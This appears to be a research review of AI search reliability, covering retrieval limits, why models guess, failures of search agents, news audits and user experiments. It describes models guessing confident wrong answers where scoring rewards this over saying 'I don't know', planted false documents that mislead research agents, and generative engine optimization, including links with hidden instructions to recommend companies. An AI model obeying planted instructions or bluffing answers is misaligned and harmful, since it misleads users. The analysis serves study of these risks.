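One remedy is to keep a separate embedding for each word and match every word of the query with the closest word in the document. After training on LIMIT, a model of this kind found 99.8% of the correct documents for new queries, while a much larger model with one embedding per text found 6.8%. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that some ranking tasks need exponentially larger embeddings if each text gets only one. The drawback of storing an embedding for each word is a much larger index. *Latent Terms* (2026) recovered much of the loss on LIMIT by extracting keyword-like terms from ordinary embedding models, which suggests that these models capture details that comparing one embedding per text doesn't use.

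A search service can also fetch many passages and have a stronger language model choose among them. When Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly. This method is too slow for billions of pages, so it can help only if the right page is among those fetched.

### Why models guess when they lack the answer

When a search finds nothing useful, language models often produce an answer anyway instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

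Birthdays are arbitrary facts, because nothing else about a person reveals them. Many texts mention Einstein's birthday, so models rarely get it wrong, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear in the training text only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. The number of facts that appear only once helps to estimate how many are missing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird is from a new species is about 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied it to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

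The 2025 version allows for questions and for answers of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate on arbitrary facts satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements of such facts in the training text, and s is the share of those statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the text. E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text.

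Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then s is 20%, and the next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong, assuming that questions about people come up as often as they do in the training text. With only 10,000 statements, the term containing √N would be about 90 percentage points, which is too large for the formula to give a useful minimum error rate.

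The bound applies to a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Most texts that mention a birthday give a date, so a base model that imitates them well will also give a date, even for someone who does not appear in its training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, with a large δ. Later training can therefore reduce hallucination by making a model imitate its training text less closely.

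Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have been rewarding guesses. Of the ten widely used language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, so it looks like the better model despite its 36 wrong answers.

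The researchers propose that each test should announce a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected gain, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is greater than zero, where p is the model's chance of being right and t is the threshold. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because it would gain 0.2 points on average. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points and the same model should decline, because it would lose 1 point on average. In the earlier example, a 75% threshold would leave the cautious model with 60 points and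 the guesser with −44.

The argument shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination results from it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) provide some evidence that models differ in how often they guess. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, they gave four openly available models passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Google's Gemma declined to answer in 58% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron in fewer than 1%. All four had already got these questions wrong from memory, so a guess was unlikely to be right. The difference between models suggests that developers can change how often a model guesses after a failed search.

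Search makes the bound less important, because a fetched page can supply a birthday that the training text mentions once or never. But the model still has an incentive to guess when the search fails, and search does little to prevent errors unrelated to missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Searching in several steps

A basic RAG system searches once and answers from whatever it finds. Many newer services use an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine. The agent reads the results, decides what is still missing and searches again. This helps most with questions that join two facts, such as who owns the company that runs the Ardholm ferry. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent not to search for the whole question, because the two facts may not appear on the same page. In this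 example, the agent should first find the company, then search for its owner.

Searching again also helps when an agent simply fails to find the right page. If each search had an independent 90% chance of finding it, two searches would find it 99% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because an agent that has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again. Its queries can also drift away from what the user asked, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of these systems, calls retrieval drift.

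More searching does not reliably produce better answers. *NoteVQA* (2026) is a test built from questions people had asked in online communities. With search tools, a large Chinese model corrected 33 of its wrong answers but got 28 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, a net gain of 5 out of 252. Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20 for two small agents. The share of correct pages found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy barely changed.

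They then traced where the information was getting lost. When they put a correct page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a page with the decisive information in only about 40% of runs. When they placed the decisive passage directly in the text the model was reading, accuracy rose by 57 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and by 26 for Nemotron, compared with unaided search. Nemotron gained less partly because it often kept searching even though it had the passage from the start. In 19 of 51 runs, it used up its 20 rounds and returned nothing. These experiments used only about 25 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

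On the difficult questions in this study, finding information was much harder than condensing it. Three of the four models answered more than 93% of questions correctly when given passages that contained the answer. Qwen3.5 answered 29% correctly when it worked as a search agent on an overlapping set of questions. This counts against the claim that generative AI is a better search tool, because the claim treats finding and condensing as a single strength, and a better search tool has to be good at finding things.

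In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,243 failed runs by eight agents on hard research questions. They judged that 22.8% had failed because the agent never looked in the right place. In the other 77.2%, the main fault was that the agent mishandled what it had found. For example, it might settle too early on a candidate answer that fitted only some of the clues, or accept one that broke a condition in the question. Agents that searched more had fewer failures from not looking in the right place, but more from mishandling a long list of candidates and conditions.

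Another 2026 study, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, attributed between 52% and 64% of errors to failed retrieval in five of the six agents it examined, and found that the agents' queries were more at fault than the search engine. The two studies probably differ mainly in how they classify the same kind of failure. An agent that settles on the wrong person early will stop looking for the right one, which one researcher may call poor judgement and another a failure to retrieve. Liang and colleagues also report that the correct answer appeared word for word in the fetched text in only 25% of the failed runs. In most of the others, the agent had probably never seen the answer, whatever its first mistake was. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) supports this reading. On BrowseComp, a test built from facts that are hard to find, it found that about 78%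 of failed runs went wrong before the agent had settled on a reliable direction.

When a search takes several steps, an early mistake can also affect the later ones. When Pagadala and colleagues began a conversation with a model's own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, even though the passages it was given contained the right answer. The other three models lost two points or less. False pages can also mislead research agents. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote authoritative-looking documents that supported false conclusions. These documents could lead agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, to endorse those conclusions in their reports. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

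Some of these errors can be repaired. Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review failed runs by the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, find the step where each went wrong and suggest a different approach from there. This corrected 17% of the failed runs, compared with 9% when Kimi started again without the review, and raised Kimi's overall accuracy from 34% to 45%. But GPT-5.5 reviewed only runs already known to have failed. A search company usually doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, so it would have to review correct answers too and might make some of them wrong.

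### From causes to error rates

Theory can explain why these errors happen, but not how often they occur in use. The bound on hallucination depends on what people ask, so a service asked mostly about celebrities will make fewer errors than one asked mostly about obscure people. Weller and colleagues proved that a given embedding cannot retrieve some combinations of documents, but they could not predict which kinds, or whether anyone would ask for them.

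The studies of agents are limited in a different way, because they use deliberately hard questions. A collection of 1,243 failures also contains no successes, so it shows which faults are common among failed runs but not how often runs fail. Even the simple multiplication is sensitive to its inputs. If the service fetched the right page 98% of the time instead of 90%, the share of sound answers would rise from 81% to 88%. Finding the real rate of wrong answers requires checking a sample of answers from working services against their sources.

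## Audits of AI search answers and citations

Auditors of AI search put a fixed set of questions to a working service and have people check the answers. The error rate depends on which questions the auditors choose and on whether they count only false statements as errors or missing links as well. Two careful audits of the same product can therefore produce very different error rates.

### The Tow Center's test of news citations

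In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries.

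The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Many of the links were also useless, including 154 of Grok 3's citations that led to error pages.

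These figures do not show that ordinary search is better in general. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results, so Google could not fail. A word index is also best at finding exact strings of words, whereas most people search in their own words. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool might have had no access to the article. In those cases it should have declined to answer, and the test gives good evidence that the tools of early 2025 seldom did.

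### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger audit using ordinary news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added opinions that its source did not contain.

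The study announced in EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, including some that gave no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. The press release presented the 45% as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news, although it also counts answers whose only significant problem was a missing source.

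Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The other three products ranged from 30% to 37%, and without Gemini the overall figure would have been about 34%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated a joke from a satirical programme as fact. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

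The type of question mattered about as much as the product. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing. The rate was 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, a question that calls for judgement as well as current facts.

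Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The raters also worked for organizations with a stake in the result, since the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. Nobody applied the same five criteria to a page of search results or a summary written by a person. Some news articles would presumably lose marks for missing context too.

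The BBC published its own earlier version of the study in February 2025. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The comparison is not exact, because the BBC switched to the free versions of the products for the second round, but it suggests that such figures go out of date quickly.

### Newer tests

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, alongside new survey data. The figure describes the products of mid-2025. Newer audits measure different things, so their results cannot simply replace it.

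The nearest equivalent to the sourcing figure comes from a Washington University in St. Louis paper on Google's AI Overviews. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the paper found that the cited pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims. That looks much better than the EBU's 31%, but the EBU counted answers and the paper counted claims. If an answer makes five claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one of them lacks it is

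1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 44%

An unsupported claim can still be true, and the EBU's journalists counted only problems they considered significant. The two figures therefore cannot show whether sourcing has improved.

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a test that scored chatbots and search engines on the same questions. NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) carried NPR's report, and Abu-Fadel gives the detailed counts. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

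NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information. That rule favoured the search engines, since a user might open a false link on a page that passed.

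The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the ordinary links below them, but results differed widely between companies. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the summaries counted as failures still included useful context. With only 30 questions, a few awkward ones could also account for many of the failures. The result still counts against the idea that a list of links is always safer.

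In a separate audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots still sometimes rely on propaganda. It asked them in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. DeepSeek supported a false figure with an article from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and Copilot cited one of a network of 13 fake news sites.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a longer series of tests, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. The errors were often about rules that had changed or that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which auditors would miss if they asked each question only once.

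### AI search compared with ordinary search

Two large studies from 2025 compared AI search directly with ordinary search. They looked mainly at sources and content, and did not mark most answers right or wrong. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI systems. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, compared Google and Bing with six AI services on 55,936 queries.

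Both studies found that AI search reaches websites that ordinary search does not show. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the sites that Google's AI Overviews used were missing from the first ten ordinary results, and 27% from the first hundred. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 37% of sites appeared only in AI results, even though AI answers averaged 4.3 links and pages of ordinary results averaged 10.3.

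This wider range of sources did not give users more information. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model identify the main ideas in the results for each query, then measured the share each system mentioned. The AI systems averaged between 71% and 78%, and ordinary search averaged 78%, although the researchers counted only the titles and short extracts on the first page of ordinary results. The first five links usually contained most of the ideas. The queries on which the systems differed most were often vague or incomplete, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". On these, ordinary search covered 67% of the ideas and AI Overviews covered 55%. Ten links can cover more interpretations of an unclear question than a written answer, which tends to address only one or two.

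The AI systems also differed greatly in how much they relied on what their models learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o with an optional search tool typically gave no links, while AI Overviews typically gave nine. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Such answers may be correct, and a search adds little when the question is about a country's capital, but they give the user no source to check them against.

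Relying on memory did the most harm on recent events. For topics trending on Google, GPT-4o with optional search covered 51% of the main ideas, compared with 67% for ordinary search. A version of GPT-4o that always searches covered 72%, the most of any system Kirsten and colleagues tested on these topics. Both versions are sold as GPT-4o by the same company, so most of the gap between them probably comes from how often they search. A company can fix this fairly easily by paying for more searches.

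AI search did not choose better sources overall. Zhang and colleagues scored sites with credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that rates news outlets, and Gemini came last. But 41% of Gemini's rated citations went to Wikipedia, which received −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, so anyone who trusts Wikipedia more than those raters do would rank Gemini higher. The AI services posed roughly the same security risk as ordinary search. At least two security companies flagged as malicious between 0.23% and 0.34% of the sites the AI services cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

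### One answer in place of ten links

A single written answer may hide disagreement between sources that a page of links can show. Kirsten and colleagues collected chatbot users' questions that call for a yes, a no or something in between. They had a language model label each of Google's first ten results and each AI answer. All ten results had the same label for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems gave a plain yes or no in 74% of their answers, so they often gave a definite answer where Google's results were mixed.

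The sources probably disagreed less than the 16% suggests. Nine pages with the answer "yes" and one with "usually" would count as a split, and the short extract on a results page may leave out the answer. A definite answer can also be an improvement when one side is wrong, as with the bombed monastery.

More seriously, the definite answer may change. When the researchers asked the same questions again five minutes later, with randomness turned off in the systems that allowed it, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed label, depending on the system. AI Overviews first answered correctly that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then five minutes later answered that it does.

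These reversals give a rough minimum error rate without anyone looking up the correct answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions twice and changes its answer to 20 of them. If each question has only one correct label, at least one answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, which makes at least 20 errors in 200 answers, or 10%. By the same reasoning, the observed reversal rates of 9% to 27% imply minimum error rates of about 5% to 14%. These estimates are uncertain because "yes" and "it depends" may both be reasonable answers, and the model that assigned the labels could make mistakes. The true error rate could also be much higher, since a system can give the same wrong answer both times.

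Ordinary search results also change, but more slowly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, Google's ordinary results overlapped 45% with the earlier ones, compared with 18% for the pages AI Overviews drew on. The main ideas in the AI answers stayed much the same, so the system often found similar information on different pages.

### Pages written to influence AI answers

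An AI answer may recommend only two or three products, so sellers have a strong reason to make sure theirs is among them. Marketers call this work generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of adjusting a page so that it ranks higher in search results. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides generative engine optimization into two tasks.

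The seller's text must first get into the material that the AI system fetches. To achieve this, the marketer writes several short texts, each worded to resemble different versions of a likely question. In symbols, the marketer chooses a text b to

maximize the average of Sim(q, b) over likely questions q, with length(b) ≤ L

Sim is the search system's similarity score, and L is a limit on length. The other task is to influence the model once it has read the text, for example by adding statistics, citations or technical terms. Wen and colleagues give the example of a tourist asking what to do in Los Angeles. If enough posts on well-known sites praise the French dip sandwich, it may appear in the answer as a top recommendation.

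Companies such as Profound and AirOps offer sellers a service that repeatedly queries live AI systems to see which sites they cite, then places content on those sites, including the discussion site Reddit. Academic researchers have mostly studied an easier problem, usually assuming that the system has already fetched the seller's text. Only one of the five academic studies that Wen and colleagues compare used live AI services. The published research therefore provides little evidence of how often the technique works in practice.

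Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China in which language models allegedly recommended products that were poor or did not exist. Search engines can also be manipulated, but they usually label paid results as advertisements. Text that a seller plants in an AI system's sources reaches the user as an unlabeled part of the answer.

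Governments have tried the same approach with political claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots. NPR's results suggest that by 2026 chatbots usually resisted this kind of material, at least when reliable sources had covered the story. Abu-Fadel reports that other researchers, including Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Chatbots may find false commercial claims harder to resist, since fact-checkers rarely investigate products such as office chairs or moisturizers.

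### How far the audits support the claim about reliability

Auditors tend to choose questions that are difficult or about the news, partly because news organizations and fact-checkers run many of the audits. News is a small part of what people look up. According to Advanced Television, only 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news. Kirsten and colleagues found almost no errors on questions about capital cities. People who mostly ask about settled facts will see far fewer mistakes than the EBU's figures suggest, though those following an election may see about as many.

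A fair comparison with ordinary search would give the same questions to a chatbot and to a person with a search engine, then grade both final answers by the same rule. NPR came closest, but it graded pages of links without assessing what a reader would conclude from them. A reader might ignore a false result, or believe it and never reach the accurate one further down.

The audits support part of the claim that language models are most reliable at finding and condensing information. AI search is usually right about stable, well-documented facts, and in NPR's test chatbots handled known falsehoods better than search engines did. It is less reliable on developing stories and at matching statements to sources. None of these audits tested the same models on programming or other work, so they cannot show that search is the *most* reliable use.

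The links in an AI answer make it more reliable only for people who open them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. Many users will therefore accept wrong answers that they could have caught by opening the cited page.

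## Experiments comparing chatbot users with search engine users

Audits grade an AI search service's answers, but what people get from the service also depends on what they ask and whether they notice mistakes. Some researchers have therefore tested users by giving everyone the same task, randomly assigning each person to a chatbot or a search engine, and comparing how the two groups do. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so the experiment can show whether the tool caused a difference in the results.

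### Choosing a vehicle

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business. Participants chose between two SUVs five times, and the right choice was always the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered single questions but could not hold a conversation.

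People using the language model took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. They also made fewer queries (1.9 compared with 2.5) because they asked for more in each one. On the first four pairs, the language model group chose correctly 95% of the time and the search group 92%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers picked it because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, while the task called for the space with the seats folded down. In the language model group, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. The wrong figure was oddly small for such a large vehicle, yet nobody who saw it asked again. Most of those who chose correctly had worded their query in a way that produced the right figure. Afterwards, the two groups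 rated their tools as equally reliable.

Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious the mistakes are. Suppose one choice in ten is like the 4Runner, and the two groups are equally accurate on the rest. Over 100 choices, the language model would save 180 minutes and cause about five extra mistakes, which is a little under 40 minutes saved per extra mistake. That may be worthwhile for someone choosing films to watch, but it is far too little for someone buying vans.

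In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a language model. For some of them, the tool highlighted a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult question, accuracy was 26% without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting, mainly because people who saw a red number asked again. A third group, which also saw high-confidence numbers in green, reached 58%. However, the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query after the first, so asking again was bound to help. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake, or give a wrong number a high probability.

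### Learning political facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

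Researching a topic made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, whichever tool they used. The researchers estimated this benefit at 0.26 in their statistical model, and the difference between chatbots and search engines at only 0.02. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on the two topics and search users spent 19.8, a much smaller saving than in the vehicle experiment.

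The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong, because the trial rules out a very large difference between the tools but not a moderate one. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Relative to the benefit of 0.26, chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search engines to 50% more effective.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two nationally representative American samples, one asked about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned roughly as much as Google users, and both groups learned more than people with no help. The ChatGPT users also understood the material better.

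These subjects suit a language model because there is a great deal of reliable text about them. The audits found far more errors on developing stories, so an experiment on one might turn out differently.

A chatbot can also do well when someone else has chosen its sources. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned voters to use either an ordinary digital voter guide or a chatbot they had built with access to California's official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This supports the view that models are good at condensing information, but the experiment did not compare the chatbot with a search engine.

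### Making medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which the chatbot users did worse. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache during a night out. The 1,298 British participants had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home except a language model, and most relied on internet search or what they already knew.

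The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose what to do about as well as the chatbot users did, and was better at naming the condition. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if 33 out of 100 chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 46 out of 100 people in the control group would.

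Transcripts show how the chatbot users lost their advantage. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

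The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Command R+ could search the web, but its users also did worse than the control group at naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. Better medical knowledge could raise the models' score for choosing what to do, but it could add only about five percentage points to their score for naming conditions. Most of the loss in naming conditions came from the conversation. A newer model might reduce that loss by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, and by giving one clear recommendation. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated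 patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much better than real people did. Developers therefore need to test new models on real people to find out whether the problem remains.

### How deeply people learn

Someone can find the right answer and still learn little from it. The marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun examined this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

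*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In one, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In another, 1,979 people typed a query and received the same prepared information, either as a summary or as a set of linked websites. A third compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews.

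Across these experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They wrote shorter advice, and their texts resembled one another more. The effect also appeared when both groups received the same facts, so it cannot be due only to ChatGPT giving worse information. Melumad and Yun think that people learn more when they have to find and combine sources themselves.

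According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research also rated the advice based on language models as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. The results still don't measure how much the writers knew, since longer and more varied advice about tomatoes could contain more mistakes. The writers were also paid the same however good their advice was, which gave them a reason to finish quickly, and a summary makes that easier.

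In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) did test knowledge, and over a longer period. They invited 80 people to spend eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, with AI Overviews turned off. At the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 out of 17 and the Google group 12.9.

According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT users had worse learning outcomes, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group completed the study, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. If there were no real difference between the tools, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in Google's favour about 7% of the time.

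The largest differences were on questions that required people to apply what they had learned. In the Google group, 95% could interpret a nutrition label correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label. The diaries also suggest that ChatGPT users checked information less often. Google users described checking it against another source in 19% of their entries, compared with 3% for ChatGPT users.

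These results are compatible with the finding that chatbots and search engines teach political facts about equally well. A summary may be enough to help someone recognize that a statement is true, but not to help them read a label or advise a friend, which take more understanding.

*Althea* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true, over two rounds. In the second round, people who had searched for themselves were right 77% of the time, compared with about 58% for two groups who had used a fact-checking chatbot and 49% for a control group. The figures for the chatbot and control groups cover only claims they had already seen, which should, if anything, have raised their scores.

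### AI summaries in search results

Most people now encounter AI search without choosing it, when a summary appears above their ordinary results. In the tracking data from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. We can't conclude from this comparison that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them mainly for simple questions, which people would have been less likely to follow up anyway.

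*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their everyday searches for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

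Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to other websites 0.38 times on average when they saw the summary, compared with 0.61 times when the extension hid it. The summaries reduced clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches that led to no outside website from 54% to 72%. On searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. In a later abstract, Agarwal (2026) revised the reduction in clicks to 39.8%.

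Hiding the summaries made no difference to how people rated Google. Both groups gave it average scores of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. But people who saw summaries were just as satisfied after opening fewer pages, so the summaries may have saved them effort without their noticing. The researchers did not check whether either group found correct answers.

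The extension sent another 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, and those who stayed gave Google average scores of only 2.9 to 3.2 on the same three questions. These results don't show that people dislike chatbots they have chosen to use, because the extension made even someone who only wanted their bank's login page go through a conversation to reach it.

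The effect may also depend on whose website the summary appears on. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a Washington Post experiment with 37,561 readers who used its website's search box in autumn 2024. Some saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles. The study reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and led them to consume more shared information. A newspaper that summarizes its own articles keeps readers on its site, whereas Google's summaries keep them away from the sites that supplied the information.

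### Faster information and better information

Most of these results fit Covello's view that AI search would mainly save people time, not find them better information. Time savings ranged from about a tenth for political research to about half for choosing a vehicle. Accuracy was usually no better than with search, and much worse when the model made a mistake that users failed to notice. One exception is Taylor and Richey's finding of better comprehension.

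Chatbots do not always save time, either. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), participants looked for a live event to attend, using a conventional page with filters, a chatbot or a combination of the two. People who had only the chatbot took longer and were less satisfied, partly because some kept rewording their requests. A model can work out the one right answer to a question about cargo space, but someone planning an evening out may not know what they want until they have looked through a list.

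This experiment also measured the quality of what people found by asking each participant the most they would pay for the event they had chosen. The researchers draw a price at random, and the participant buys at that price only if it is no higher than the stated maximum. Economists use this procedure to encourage honest answers, since a participant who states too little may miss a bargain and one who states too much may have to overpay.

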